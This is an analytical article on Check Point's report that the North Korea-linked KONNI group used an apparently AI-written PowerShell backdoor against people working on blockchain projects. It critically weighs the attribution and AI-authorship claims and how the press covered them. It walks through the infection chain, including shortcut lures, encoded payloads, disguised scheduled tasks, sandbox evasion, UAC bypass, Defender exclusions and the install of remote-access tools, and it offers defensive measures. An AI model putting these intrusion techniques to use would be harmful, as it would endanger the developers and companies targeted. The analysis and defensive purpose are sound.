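# The KONNI group's AI-generated malware against blockchain developers: Check Point's January 2026 report and its evidence

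## What Check Point reported, and the background needed to follow it

KONNI is a hacking group that security researchers link to North Korea and trace back to at least 2014. On 22 January 2026, the research arm of the Israeli security company Check Point published *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors*, an analysis of malicious files that the group appeared to be sending to software developers. The files installed a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return to a computer and run commands on it. The researchers concluded that AI had written this backdoor, and much of the news coverage led with that conclusion.

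Check Point Research opened with four findings:

- It was tracking a phishing campaign, that is, an attempt to trick people into opening something harmful, and it linked the campaign to KONNI.
- It saw signs that the campaign reached Japan, Australia and India, although KONNI had mostly worked against South Korea.
- The lures, documents made to look legitimate so that the victim opens a malicious file, were meant for software developers and engineers with knowledge of, or access to, blockchain systems, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run.
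- The backdoor was AI-generated, meaning that most of its text came from an AI model.

The lures resembled ordinary project documents. They described a system's architecture, the technologies it would use and a development timeline, and some included budgets and delivery milestones. Check Point Research inferred that the attackers wanted access to the computers on which companies build software, since a developer's machine may hold server passwords, credentials for online services and access to cryptocurrency wallets. This is a reasonable inference about the attackers' intent, but the researchers described no actual theft.

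### Scripts, command servers and other terms

PowerShell is the scripting language built into Windows. Administrators use it to automate routine work, such as creating accounts or changing settings on many machines at once. It also suits intruders because it is already on the victim's computer, it can change almost anything an administrator can, and its presence alone arouses no suspicion.

Attackers control a backdoor through a command server, a computer that the backdoor contacts at intervals to report on the infected machine and collect instructions. The infected machine usually opens the connection, because most firewalls block unsolicited connections from outside, while a connection going out of a company's network looks much like someone visiting a website.

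Programmers often leave notes, called comments, in their code for human readers, and the computer ignores them. In a language such as C++, a tool called a compiler translates the programmer's text into numerical instructions for the processor. It drops the comments, and usually the layout and many of the names the programmer chose. An analyst who later obtains the compiled program can work out what it does but cannot recover the comments. Windows normally runs a PowerShell script directly from its text, so the comments remain unless somebody deletes them. KONNI's backdoor was a PowerShell script, and the debate about who or what wrote it is possible only for that reason, because Check Point's argument depends heavily on comments that a compiler would have removed.

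Because scripts are easy to read, many attackers obfuscate them, rewriting the code so that it runs the same but is hard to read or to match against known malware. For example, they might replace each letter of a command with a sum whose answer stands for that letter. The computer has to reverse the obfuscation before it can run the program, so a patient analyst can reverse it too. If the attacker obfuscated the whole original script, the analyst also recovers its comments. Check Point Research found the January backdoor heavily obfuscated but could still quote comments from it.

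Researchers get many malware samples from VirusTotal, a public service where people upload suspicious files and dozens of antivirus programs scan them. Researchers can search and download the uploaded files. They can often see which country a file was uploaded from, but seldom who uploaded it or why. The uploader may be a victim, a company's security team, another researcher, or an attacker checking whether the antivirus programs detect the file. Check Point's evidence for Japan, Australia and India consisted of VirusTotal uploads from those countries.

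### Who KONNI are

KONNI was first the name of a spying program. Paul Rascagneres of Talos, Cisco's threat research group, gave it that name in 2017, after it had gone unnoticed for more than three years. He found four campaigns, one in 2014, one in 2016 and two in 2017. Each began with an email attachment that showed the victim something harmless while it installed the malware. The 2014 attachment showed a photograph of a temple in Myanmar. The 2016 attachment had a file name about a North Korean hydrogen bomb destroying Manhattan, and the 2017 attachments opened lists of contacts at the United Nations, UNICEF and embassies with links to North Korea. The first version of the program only stole data, such as keystrokes and saved browser information, while the last could also take screenshots and run any command its operator sent.

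Rascagneres concluded only that the author had a real interest in North Korea, and he did not blame any government. The trade publication SecurityWeek titled its article *Cyberspies Use KONNI Malware to Target North Korea*. Researchers later used the name KONNI for the people using the malware as well, and came to believe they worked for the North Korean state.

According to Check Point Research, the group usually spies on South Korean diplomats, government bodies, academics and non-governmental organisations. It typically uses spear-phishing, sending messages tailored to particular recipients, often with a document about events on the Korean Peninsula. The American email security company Proofpoint reported in *TA406 Pivots to the Front* that the group also began targeting Ukrainian government bodies in February 2025, after earlier interest in Russian ones.

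KONNI continued to spy on diplomats and think tanks after the January blockchain campaign. On 22 September 2026 the American firm SOCRadar described an operation against people and organisations concerned with Ukraine. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean cybercriminals target Ukraine-focused groups with new malware*, called it an apparent attempt to gather intelligence on the war. According to Antipov (2026), in *Konni атакует Украину через документы о мирных переговорах*, a Russian-language news report on the same findings, the lures included a paper on how the war might end and the CV of a Ukrainian social researcher. The malware, which SOCRadar named VelvetCake, had few functions of its own and fetched PowerShell scripts from its command server as the operators needed them.

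The KONNI group goes by several other names. Microsoft calls it Opal Sleet (formerly Osmium). Microsoft names state-backed groups after weather, with one family name per country, and "Sleet" is the family name for North Korea. Proofpoint calls the group TA406, and The Hacker News, a security news site, also lists the names Earth Imp and Vedalia.

These names are not exact synonyms, because analysts infer which activity belongs to a "group". Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya (2026), in *Beyond Lazarus*, a study of North Korea's hacking organisations, define the unit they track as a cluster of malicious activity with characteristic victims, tools, servers and methods. Each firm sees a different share of the activity and draws its own boundaries. Proofpoint wrote that TA406 "overlaps" with Opal Sleet and Konni, which is a weaker claim than saying they are the same group. Microsoft's table of equivalent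 names lists another firm's label, Velvet Chollima, beside three separate North Korean groups. Paganini (2026), in *North Korea–linked KONNI uses AI to build stealthy malware tooling*, gave Kimsuky as another name for KONNI, although Microsoft lists Kimsuky separately.

### The attacks on Android phones

Two months before Check Point's report, KONNI was in the news for a different kind of attack. *State-Sponsored Remote Wipe Tactics Targeting Android Devices*, published by the South Korean firm Genians on 10 November 2025, described how the group had remotely erased people's phones and tablets.

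The attackers began with emails that imitated South Korea's National Tax Service, among others. Once inside a victim's computer, they stayed for a long time, watching what the victim did and collecting passwords, including those for Google accounts. Google's Find Hub service lets the owner of a lost Android device locate or wipe it. The attackers signed in as the victim, used the service to check that the victim was out, and wiped the victim's phone and tablet. They repeated the wipe command more than three times, which delayed the victim's attempts to restore the devices. While the phone was out of action, they used the victim's computer, where the messaging service KakaoTalk was still logged in, to send malware to the victim's contacts.

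One of the hijacked KakaoTalk accounts belonged to a counsellor who supports young North Korean defectors. On 5 September 2025 the attackers used it to send a defector student a malicious file disguised as a stress-relief program. Ten days later they sent such files in bulk from another victim's account. Genians Security Center knew of no earlier case of a state-backed group using Find Hub against its users. Mobile ID World's *North Korean APT Abuses Google's Find Hub to Remotely Wipe Devices* reports that Google confirmed the attackers used stolen passwords and did not exploit any flaw in Android or Find Hub.

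### How a threat report is made

Analysts at a security company usually start with files. They find some on VirusTotal and receive others from customers, whose security products send back records called telemetry. These records can show that a file was in circulation on a certain date. For example, Rascagneres found that one component from the 2016 campaign had appeared in Cisco's telemetry in August 2015, and he took this as a sign of a campaign nobody had yet identified.

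The analysts then read the code, and they may run it on an isolated computer to see what it changes and which servers it contacts. After that they compare it with older malware, looking for shared code, reused file names, and similar servers and habits. Some of these links are strong. For example, Rascagneres noticed that later versions of KONNI contained code copied from earlier ones and checked for files that the earlier ones would have left behind. He inferred that the attackers had returned to the same victims.

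Other links are weak evidence on their own. SOCRadar's analysts saw that the people behind the Ukrainian operation were active mainly during Korean working hours, but South Korea and Japan share North Korea's time zone. Antipov notes that the analysts gave the timing weight only in combination with other signs. They had medium confidence in their attribution, the judgement that KONNI carried out the operation.

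Analysts seldom see the attackers at work, or most of the people attacked. Check Point Research's technical appendix identifies 31 files and eleven internet addresses, but the researchers named no victim and described no victim's computer. They called the campaign phishing, but did not know how the link to the malicious download had reached anyone. They could therefore describe what the files were capable of, but not what harm they had done. Genians had better evidence of what happened to victims. Its investigators examined the computers of several people who had opened the stress-relief file, recovered further malware that the attackers had installed afterwards, and used access records to reconstruct the order in which the intruders had moved through one victim's accounts.

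Cisco, Genians and Check Point also sell security products. Cisco's post on KONNI ends with a list of Cisco products that detect it. Genians illustrates its conclusion with screenshots of its own monitoring software and calls adopting that type of product "essential". Check Point published a second, less technical version of its report for customers, *AI-Powered North Korean Konni Malware Targets Developers*, which recommends "AI-driven threat prevention", the kind of product the company sells.

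None of this makes the findings false. Check Point published digital fingerprints of the malware files, so rival firms can look for the same samples and see whether they behave as described. A company that made up malware would soon be found out. But fingerprints can't show whether AI wrote the malware. Outsiders have less evidence to check on that question, and a firm that sells AI defences has more to gain if the answer is yes.

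### Three claims that need different evidence

Check Point makes separate claims about what the files do, who sent them and whether an AI wrote part of them. Anyone who has the files can test what they do. The case for KONNI as the sender rests on resemblance to earlier attacks, which can mislead if groups share tools or copy each other. The case for AI authorship rests on the style of the code, which looked to the researchers like the work of a large language model, an AI system trained on text and code that writes either on request. Either of these last two claims could be true without the other. For example, KONNI could have sent a backdoor written entirely by a person.

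Check Point Research called the backdoor "AI-generated" in its key findings, wrote of strong indications of "AI-assisted development" in the analysis, and referred in its conclusion to the "apparent use" of an AI-written backdoor. These descriptions imply different degrees of AI involvement and of certainty. AI-assisted code, for example, is code that a person produced with some help from a model, and that help may amount to a few lines.

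Check Point was the first to drop the qualifications as the story spread. Its customer version states without qualification that the backdoor is AI-generated and adds that AI in cyber attacks is now "operational". Four days after the original analysis, Check Point Research's weekly bulletin, *26th January* (2026), also left out the doubt and said that the backdoors "steal credentials". The full analysis describes no such function, only a program that reports basic details of the computer and runs whatever code the command server returns, which could include code for stealing passwords.

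Press headlines often merged the claims. The German technology site heise ran its story as *North Korean cybercriminals are using an AI-generated PowerShell backdoor*, which states both the culprit and the AI authorship as fact, although the article says only that the backdoor "appears" to be the work of AI. *Konni Hacker Group Escalates Attacks, Uses AI to Develop Malware Targeting Developers* (2026), from the Thai cybersecurity response team ThaiCERT, has a similarly definite title, but its text mentions only evidence suggesting AI assistance. The Hacker News reported the doubt about AI further down, but its opening sentence said Konni had been "observed" using AI-generated malware, and it described the three countries from which people had uploaded samples as countries the campaign "has targeted". TechRadar's headline, *More AI malware has been found*, also stated the AI claim without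 qualification.

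## The malicious files: what happened on an infected computer

Check Point Research analyzed the files to work out how an infection proceeded. The attackers had split the attack among several small programs, each of which did one task and then started the next.

### From the link to the hidden files

The earliest step the researchers could see was a link to a file on Discord, a chat service that many software developers use. Discord stores the files users share and gives each one a web address, so attackers can use it as free storage. A link to a well-known service also attracts less suspicion than one to an unfamiliar website. Following the link downloaded a ZIP archive.

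Check Point Research did not know how the link reached its recipients, but some of the coverage relied on guesses. TechRadar wrote that KONNI "was mailing" its lures to IT technicians, and ThaiCERT wrote that the attack began with phishing emails. DigiCert (2026), an American internet security company, wrote in a weekly news summary that the lures often arrived through "spear-phishing emails or Discord links". ThaiCERT and DigiCert both cited an article in The Hacker News, which correctly reported that the route was unknown. The confusion may have come from the same article's description of a separate KONNI operation, in which the group emailed malicious links in messages that looked like financial notices.

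Email is a reasonable guess, given the group's habits, but the attackers could also have sent the link in a chat message or through a recruitment site, either of which would have bypassed a company's email filter. The full headline of Rescana's *Konni APT Targets Blockchain Development Environments with AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, a security vendor's blog post, wrongly adds "via Discord Exploits". Check Point Research described no flaw in Discord, where the attackers only stored a file.

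The archive contained two files, a PDF lure presented as project documentation and a Windows shortcut. Shortcuts, such as those on a desktop, normally just open a program or document. But a shortcut can also hold a command for Windows to run, and its creator can choose its icon. IntelFusions' *Shortcut files became the top APT lure in South Korea* (2026) explains that an attachment that looks like a document can therefore start PowerShell. Windows also normally hides a shortcut's file extension, which would otherwise show that it isn't a document. A developer who had opened the PDF and found an ordinary project description had little reason to distrust the file beside it.

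When the victim opened the shortcut, a PowerShell script inside it unpacked a Word document and a compressed archive that the attackers had hidden in the same file. They had encoded both with XOR, combining every byte with the same one-byte value. Repeating the operation restores the original. An analyst can break this encoding almost instantly by trying all 256 possible values, but a simple scanner looking for known malware inside the shortcut would miss it.

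The script then opened the Word document, so the victim saw roughly what they expected. It also unpacked the archive, which held the PowerShell backdoor, two batch files (lists of commands for Windows to run) and a small program to bypass Windows' request for administrator approval. Finally, it started the first batch file.

### How the backdoor stayed on the computer

The first batch file created a new folder, moved the backdoor and the second batch file into it, and set up a scheduled task. Windows uses scheduled tasks for routine jobs such as checking for updates. The attackers named theirs to look like a startup task for OneDrive, the Microsoft file storage service that comes with Windows. Someone glancing through the list of tasks would probably have overlooked it.

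The task ran every hour with the privileges of the logged-in user. It read an encoded copy of the backdoor from the disk, decoded it in memory and ran it. The decoded script never had to be saved to the disk, so an antivirus program that examined only stored files would have found only encoded data. The batch file then tried to start another program, which was missing, and deleted itself, removing some of the evidence of how the infection began.

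### What the backdoor did

The backdoor first checked whether it was on a real person's computer. Security companies often run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated, usually automated machine where they can watch a program safely. Many sandboxes are small virtual computers with little memory and nobody at the keyboard, so the backdoor required minimum hardware, watched for mouse movement and waited for a certain number of clicks. It also looked for programs that analysts use, such as Wireshark, which records network traffic, and IDA, which helps people read compiled code. If the computer failed any check, the backdoor stopped running.

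A failed check probably mattered little to the attackers, since the scheduled task would run the backdoor again an hour later. But the backdoor kept checking for analysts' tools after it started, and software developers are more likely than most people to use a program like Wireshark in their ordinary work. Some of the intended victims may therefore have shut the backdoor down without knowing it was there.

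Next, the backdoor used a mutex to make sure that only one copy of itself was running. A mutex is a named marker in Windows that programs use to avoid conflicts. Here, its presence indicated to a second copy that the first was still active. Without this check, the hourly task would have kept adding running copies. The marker's name included a project number that was the same in every sample Check Point Research analysed from the campaign, so defenders could search for that number as long as the attackers didn't change it.

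The backdoor then gave the computer an identifier. It ran the motherboard's serial number and another number belonging to the machine through SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of fixed length, and kept the first 16 hexadecimal characters. Two victims would almost certainly never share an identifier, and because the inputs come from the machine, the same computer would normally receive the same one if the attackers infected it again. The backdoor also added a campaign label so that the operators could tell which set of lures had brought in each victim.

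What it did next depended on its level of privilege, that is, how much Windows allowed it to change.

When the backdoor ran with an ordinary user's privileges, it tried to gain an administrator's. Windows normally shows a User Account Control prompt before a program can make changes that affect the whole computer. A few of Windows' own components are allowed to skip this prompt, and the backdoor used one of them to start a small program written by the attackers. The program's only purpose was to turn off the prompts for administrator accounts.

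Once it had administrator privileges, the backdoor deleted that program, which it no longer needed. It set Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to ignore the part of the disk where the attackers kept their files. It then ran the second batch file, which replaced the hourly task with one that had higher privileges.

The highest level is System, under which Windows runs many of its own services. If the backdoor had this level, it installed SimpleHelp, a commercial program that IT departments use to support staff remotely. The backdoor most likely reached System through the replacement task, although Check Point Research wrote only that the task ran with elevated privileges. A computer on which the backdoor never got beyond an ordinary user's privileges would not have received SimpleHelp, though summaries that list all these actions as one sequence can wrongly suggest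 that every infected computer did.

SimpleHelp, a program that lets support technicians see a person's screen and control the computer remotely, gave the attackers a second way in. Controlling a computer this way is easier than sending written commands and waiting for the output. *Inside Kimsuky's Abuse of Legitimate Remote Control Tools Across Northeast Asia*, by the South Korean security company Enki White Hat, describes the same practice in Kimsuky, another North Korean group, which installed the remote-control programs AnyDesk and Chrome Remote Desktop in the first half of 2026. Enki White Hat explained that antivirus programs tend to leave legitimate software alone, and that each extra program gives the attackers another route if they lose one. Check Point Research inferred only that KONNI's operators wanted long-term access. Its analysis does not support ThaiCERT's statement that SimpleHelp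 was the main channel for "ongoing data exfiltration", or theft of data.

### The command server and its browser check

The backdoor repeatedly sent its command server the computer's identifier and local network address, the user's name and the backdoor's own privilege level. A comment in the script gives the interval as 13 minutes, but Check Point Research found that the backdoor checked for new commands at randomised intervals, which makes the traffic harder to recognise. If the server replied with PowerShell code, the backdoor ran it in the background, so the script needed few built-in functions and the operators could add more at any time.

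Before it could do any of this, the backdoor had to pass a check meant to block everything except web browsers. A site with such a check first sends each visitor a short script and an encrypted value. A browser runs the script, decrypts the value and returns the answer in a cookie, a small piece of data that it attaches to later requests. A simple program that only downloads pages can't run the script, so the site blocks it. KONNI's backdoor downloaded the same decryption code the site used, calculated the answer and sent the cookie as a browser would.

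The server's browser check probably came with its web hosting, although The Hacker News made it sound like a precaution that the attackers took, describing the server as "safeguarded by an encryption gate". InfinityFree, a free web host, uses a browser check on all its free accounts, which customers can't turn off, according to InfinityFree's *Browser Security System*. In *Strange HTML Response with AES Script When Calling My PHP API*, a thread on the company's support forum, a customer ran into a decryption script and a test cookie of the kind that Check Point Research found. URLert, a site where people report suspicious web addresses, lists one of the parent domains used by KONNI's servers as InfinityFree's. This evidence is thin, since it rests on a resemblance and one domain, and Check Point Research did not draw this conclusion.

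If this is right, the attackers chose free hosting and then had to write extra code to get around its main drawback. InfinityFree's *Why isn't API access working on my website?* advises customers to pay for an account without the check, but payments can be traced. Getting around the check doesn't take exceptional skill. One person on the company's forum reported doing it for an Android app after time-consuming digging, and another user conceded that the system "will do little to stop a targeted attack". The check may also have helped the attackers by accident, because it would block researchers' automated scanners too.

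### The October 2025 variant and the missing program

Check Point Research also found samples of an earlier version, uploaded to VirusTotal in October 2025. This version began with an obfuscated PowerShell script, which downloaded the other parts from the attackers' server. In the later version, the shortcut contained those parts. This made the file larger and more conspicuous, but the attackers no longer depended on a download that a firewall might block or a hosting company might remove.

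The October version did much the same work with more scripts. One script silently started a second, which created a folder, moved the files into it and started a program called OneDriveUpdater. A third script then set up the scheduled task that ran the backdoor. In the later version, a single batch file did nearly all of this. Both versions used the same program to get past the administrator prompt, and both obfuscated their code by replacing letters with sums.

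OneDriveUpdater, which had no connection with Microsoft, downloaded and started the remote-control program SimpleHelp. In October, the attackers therefore tried to install SimpleHelp before the scheduled task existed. In the later version, they left OneDriveUpdater out of the package and used the backdoor to install SimpleHelp, but only when it had System privileges. The first batch file still contained the instruction to start OneDriveUpdater. On a victim's computer, that instruction would have failed and the infection would have continued.

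Check Point Research called the instruction a leftover from the previous version, and this is the most natural explanation. Somebody merged the old script with others and forgot to remove a line that no longer did anything. If so, whoever prepared the later version had the earlier one to work from, and nobody checked the result very carefully. We can't tell from this line whether a person or a model did the editing, because a model given the old script could have kept it as easily as a person could.

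The October package also included a PowerShell backdoor. Check Point Research did not report whether it had the features that made the later one look AI-written, so comparing the two backdoors can't show when KONNI began using AI to write its backdoor, if it did.

### Which parts were new

Most of the techniques were several years old, and many groups use them.

- Shortcuts: According to Antipov, researchers had recorded malicious shortcuts in KONNI's attacks on South Korea in 2023 and on Ukraine in 2025. They are common outside the group as well. IntelFusions reports that the South Korean security company AhnLab found them to be the most frequent way into the organisations it monitors in July 2026.
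- Scheduled tasks: MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists a long series of groups and malicious programs that use them. One of these, ComRAT, also used its task to launch a PowerShell script. The OneDrive disguise is common too. AhnLab saw it in one of the six types of shortcut attack it identified in July 2026, and KONNI used it again in the VelvetCake operation against Ukraine-related targets, with a task that ran every minute.
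- The administrator prompt: MITRE's *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism* records that earlier KONNI malware got past the prompt by two other methods. The one in this campaign may have been new to the group, but another malicious program in the same catalogue, KOCTOPUS, exploits the same Windows component.
- Free hosting: Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, noted that older KONNI malware often had its command servers on free web hosts.

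Check Point's evidence of AI use concerns only the backdoor script. The researchers did not suggest that a model wrote the shortcut, the batch files or the program that turned off the prompts, and the missing program suggests that at least one batch file was edited from an older one. The phrase "AI malware" in TechRadar's headline therefore describes one component of a mostly familiar attack.

In its version for customers, Check Point accepts that AI did not bring "entirely new attack techniques", but argues that it allows "faster iteration, easier customization, and greater flexibility". The KONNI files are poor evidence for this, though it may well be true in general. They show that the attackers changed their malware within a few months, but not how long the changes took or how long they would have taken without a model. The most visible change was merging several short scripts into one,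 which is a small job for anyone who can write a batch file.

### Where a defender could see or stop the attack

The attack took many steps, so a company had several chances to notice it, even without knowing who had written the backdoor.

| Stage | What a defender could notice | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Download | An archive arriving from Discord's file storage | Blocking such downloads where staff don't need them |
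| Shortcut | A shortcut in a downloaded archive, far larger than normal | A rule against opening shortcuts from archives |
| Scheduled task | A new "OneDrive" task that starts PowerShell | An alert on new tasks that run scripts |
| Administrator prompt | A change to the prompt settings | Accounts without administrator rights for daily work |
| Antivirus exclusion | A new folder that Defender ignores | Central control of antivirus settings |
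| SimpleHelp | A remote-support program the company didn't install | A list of approved programs |
| Command server | Repeated PowerShell traffic to a free web host | Blocking free hosting domains |

The shortcut is probably the best place to stop the attack, because everything that followed in the later version depended on it. Hardly anyone has a good reason to send a colleague a Windows shortcut in an archive, so a company can block the practice with little disruption. Rescana also recommends restricting compressed archives and batch files on developers' machines, which would be more disruptive because developers run scripts all day.

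Removing administrator rights from everyday accounts would also have limited the damage. The method KONNI used generally works only if the logged-in user is already an administrator, as many developers are on their own machines. Setting the prompt to its strictest level stops many such methods, but MITRE notes that earlier KONNI malware could get past even that setting.

The attackers' encoding gave limited protection. PowerShell can't run a script until it has been decoded, and Windows can pass the decoded text to an antivirus program at that point. Administrators can also set Windows to log the PowerShell code that runs, which would help investigators later.

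Deleting the backdoor would have left the prompts disabled, the Defender exclusion in place and the SimpleHelp client installed. Whoever cleaned an infected computer would also have had to reverse those changes, and then replace any passwords and access keys the attackers could have reached, preferably from another machine.

Check Point made three recommendations of its own:

- Strengthen protection against phishing in the tools developers use to work together, so that malicious files don't reach them.
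- Protect development and cloud systems with strong access controls and continuous monitoring, so that an intruder on one computer can't easily move to others.
- Use AI-driven threat prevention to block malware that nobody has seen before.

The first two suit this attack well. Protection that covers only email would miss a link sent by chat, and access controls limit what a thief can gain from one developer's computer. Check Point justified the third by arguing that AI-assisted malware can change too quickly for antivirus programs that look for known files. But defenders had the same problem with malware written and obfuscated by hand. An alert on a new task that starts PowerShell works however often the attackers rewrite the backdoor, and a product that watches for such behaviour would help whether or not it used AI.

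### What the files cannot show

The number of victims is unknown. Check Point Research listed five ZIP archives and seven shortcuts, but the attackers could have sent the same archive to one engineer or to a thousand, and some copies may not have led to an infection. The identifiers that the backdoor sent to its command servers would give a fairly exact count of infected machines, but that list would be on those servers.

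The files also can't show what the operators did once they had access, because the code that the server sent to the backdoor was not part of the package. VelvetCake worked in a similar way, and Antipov reports that SOCRadar's analysts found one of the scripts its server sent out. That script listed the victim's security software, running programs and recently opened files, took a screenshot, sent everything to the attackers and deleted its local copies. Check Point Research described no such script from the blockchain campaign. If the operators worked through SimpleHelp, their actions would not have passed through the backdoor.

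For the same reason, nobody can tell from the files whether the attackers stole anything. Paganini wrote that the backdoor enabled "ongoing command execution and data exfiltration", which accurately describes what the operators could have done with it. To establish a theft, investigators would need records from a victim's network, an examination of an infected computer, or stolen cryptocurrency traceable to an infected computer.

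## Who was targeted and who was responsible

Check Point Research had no known victim, so it inferred the targets from the lures and the VirusTotal uploads. It inferred the attacker's identity from similarities between these files and older ones.

### What the lures suggest

The lures are the better evidence about targets, because attackers usually choose documents that the intended reader has a reason to open. An engineer joining a blockchain project, or a contractor pricing the work, would want to read about its architecture and timeline. The diplomats and human rights campaigners KONNI more often targets would have little use for such documents.

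However, the lure documents would also suit readers who aren't developers. Some include budgets and delivery milestones, which matter at least as much to a project manager or an investor as to a programmer. At least one shortcut file was named as the CV of someone called Avinash, and people send CVs to recruiters and heads of department. Check Point Research did not break the lures down by type, so "people who work on blockchain projects" is a safer description of the targets than "developers".

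The files worked only on Windows, although many developers use Macs. KONNI had some experience with Macs by then. ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, noted the group's "unusual focus on macOS systems" in its activity report for April to September 2025. The attackers may have known that their targets used Windows or just reused the tools they had.

### Why an upload from Japan need not mean a victim in Japan

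Check Point Research found that submitters associated with Japan, Australia and India had uploaded "multiple samples" to VirusTotal, but it did not give a number for each country. It described the uploads as a sign of "potential" geographic expansion in the body of its analysis, and as an indication of "broader targeting" across the region in its key findings.

An uploader and a victim can easily be in different countries. A multinational may send suspicious files from all its offices to one security team, and many companies pay a contractor abroad to check such files. A researcher in Tokyo may upload a file from a colleague in Seoul. Some uploaders use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else.

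VirusTotal uploads can also miss victims. Many companies forbid staff to upload suspicious files, because the files may contain confidential material and VirusTotal's paying customers can download them. A country with several victims may therefore produce no uploads, so these samples can't show that the attackers spared South Korea.

Uploads from three countries are still better evidence than uploads from one, which could all have come from a single analyst. The files had probably circulated fairly widely. Attacks on Japan and India would also fit North Korea's past targeting. MITRE's *APT37*, a catalogue entry on another North Korean espionage group, lists both countries among that group's targets.

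### What a developer's computer can give a thief

An intruder on an ordinary office computer can usually read one person's email and documents. A developer's computer often also holds API credentials, the secret strings that programs use instead of passwords to connect to online services. An intruder may be able to use these to reach the company's servers and databases without breaking into them separately. In a blockchain company, some developers can also reach the wallets that hold customers' money, and no bank can reverse a transfer from those wallets.

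A developer's work also ends up on other people's computers. AhnLab's *June 2026 Threat Trend Report on APT Groups* (2026) reports that APT38, a North Korean group that specialises in theft, tampered with more than 140 packages on npm, a public library of reusable code. Any programmer who installed one of those packages could have received the malicious component. Contractors add a further risk because many use one machine for several clients. Check Point Research was referring to this kind of spread when it wrote of access "across multiple projects and services".

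The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 shows how much attackers can do after such a start. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe) reports that the company's first account pointed to a software engineer's laptop. Its later investigation found a longer campaign. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool in June had downloaded malicious software. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned much about the engineer and the rest of the development team.

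They then compromised other employees' devices. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools among their methods. Binance also said it had stopped 57 other North Korean break-in attempts in 2026. Investigators have not tied KONNI to this theft, but it does show that replacing an infected computer may not be enough if the intruder has already copied its contents.

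### How much North Korea steals, and which groups get the blame

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published the day after the Binance theft, attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to North Korean hackers. Of the $12.8 billion, $7.4 billion was stolen in 2026, about $6.36 billion of it from Binance and roughly $1 billion in all the other North Korean thefts that year. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the total, and the other 95 averaged about $39 million each.

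*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, counted more than $13 billion in losses to suspected North Korean hacks from 2021 through 2026. That is more than TRM Labs counted over a longer period, probably because the two firms disagree about which thefts to blame on North Korea. Their estimates of North Korea's share of the money hackers took worldwide in 2026 are closer, at 85% from TRM Labs and almost 90% from Chainalysis.

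North Korea keeps less than these stolen amounts. TRM Labs reported that companies and one blockchain's security council froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that the thieves typically hand stolen funds immediately to Chinese money launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage.

| Theft | Amount | Whom investigators or victims blamed |
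|---|---|---|
| Binance, October 2026 | More than $6 billion | TraderTraitor, according to the FBI |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.4 billion | TraderTraitor, according to the FBI |
| Bitget, reported in October 2026 | More than $387 million | North Korean hackers, according to Bitget |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | Nearly $300 million | TraderTraitor, according to the FBI |
| Munchables, 2024 | $62.5 million | Probably fake IT workers, according to Clifford and colleagues |

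TraderTraitor is the US government's name for the group Microsoft calls Jade Sleet. Clifford and colleagues mapped North Korea's hacking units in a September 2026 study for the security companies Sekoia and Kudelski Security. They name Jade Sleet and CryptoCore as the two clusters that work only for money, and believe that both grew out of APT38. The fake IT workers are North Koreans who take remote jobs under false identities, send their wages home and sometimes rob their employers. The Munchables thief eventually returned the money, apparently because it was too hard to launder.

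### KONNI's own record of theft

KONNI is not among the groups that investigators blame for the large thefts, and little is public about any smaller thefts it may have committed. Check Point Research acknowledged that blockchain targets are more typical of other North Korean groups. It also reported "indications" of earlier financially motivated and crypto-related activity by KONNI, but gave no victim, date or amount.

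The other evidence is mostly about hacker groups in general. ESET listed Konni with three other groups whose 2025 campaigns aimed at espionage, Pyongyang's political priorities and revenue, but did not say which group had which aim. The Record's *Kimsuky-linked hackers use similar tactics to attack Russia and South Korea* reports that researchers thought the main purpose was espionage, though the victims included a South Korean tax law firm, which could suggest an interest in money.

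It would not be surprising for a North Korean espionage group to turn to theft. Clifford and colleagues found that almost all the country's hacking groups do some work to make money, and they think the espionage groups do it to pay for their own operations. Kimsuky, an espionage group often linked to KONNI, is one example. On the blog of the Japanese company NTT Security, danielmiddlemass0 (2025) wrote that Kimsuky steals cryptocurrency as well as secrets, probably to fund its activities.

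Theft is therefore the most likely motive for the blockchain lures, but the attackers could have had another. Clifford and colleagues note that North Korean hackers have also collected intelligence using access they gained in order to make money.

### The case for KONNI, piece by piece

Check Point Research based its attribution on four similarities to earlier attacks.

The first was the shortcut, whose structure and sequence of actions closely matched those of shortcuts that earlier reports had attributed to KONNI. Using a malicious shortcut is almost no evidence by itself, because many groups do so. AhnLab recorded Kimsuky using them in June 2026. A match in how the shortcut is built is stronger evidence, because there are many ways to hide files inside one and unpack them. But the researchers did not list the matching features, so a reader can't judge how unusual they are. Two groups might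 also produce matching shortcuts by using the same tool.

The shortcut posing as Avinash's CV also had the same name as a file in an earlier KONNI case. Two unrelated groups would be unlikely to invent that name independently, but it had already appeared in a published report, so another group could easily have copied it.

The chain of small scripts, each with one narrow task, is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence. Programmers of all kinds divide work this way, and so do many hacking groups. This pattern also fits the October 2025 variant better than the later one, in which a single batch file carried out most of the steps.

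The best evidence of KONNI's involvement is a pair of scripts from the October variant, one of which silently started the other. Both their names and parts of their code had appeared in earlier KONNI activity. Check Point Research printed the first script beside its counterpart from a December 2024 attack. Anyone might name that script "start", but the second script's name, "simi", is a much less obvious choice. The shared code is harder to weigh, because a script that only launches another file can be very short, and short scripts with the same purpose tend to look alike.

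This last match is with the October files, so it applies to the January campaign only if the same people were behind both. That link looks strong, because the two versions shared a program and a method of obfuscation, and the later one had the leftover instruction to start OneDriveUpdater. The attribution of the December 2024 attack to KONNI is harder to check, because Check Point Research relied on earlier attributions without arguing for them again.

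### Shared tools, copying and imitation

Together, the four similarities make coincidence very unlikely. They are less useful for ruling out somebody else who had KONNI's old files.

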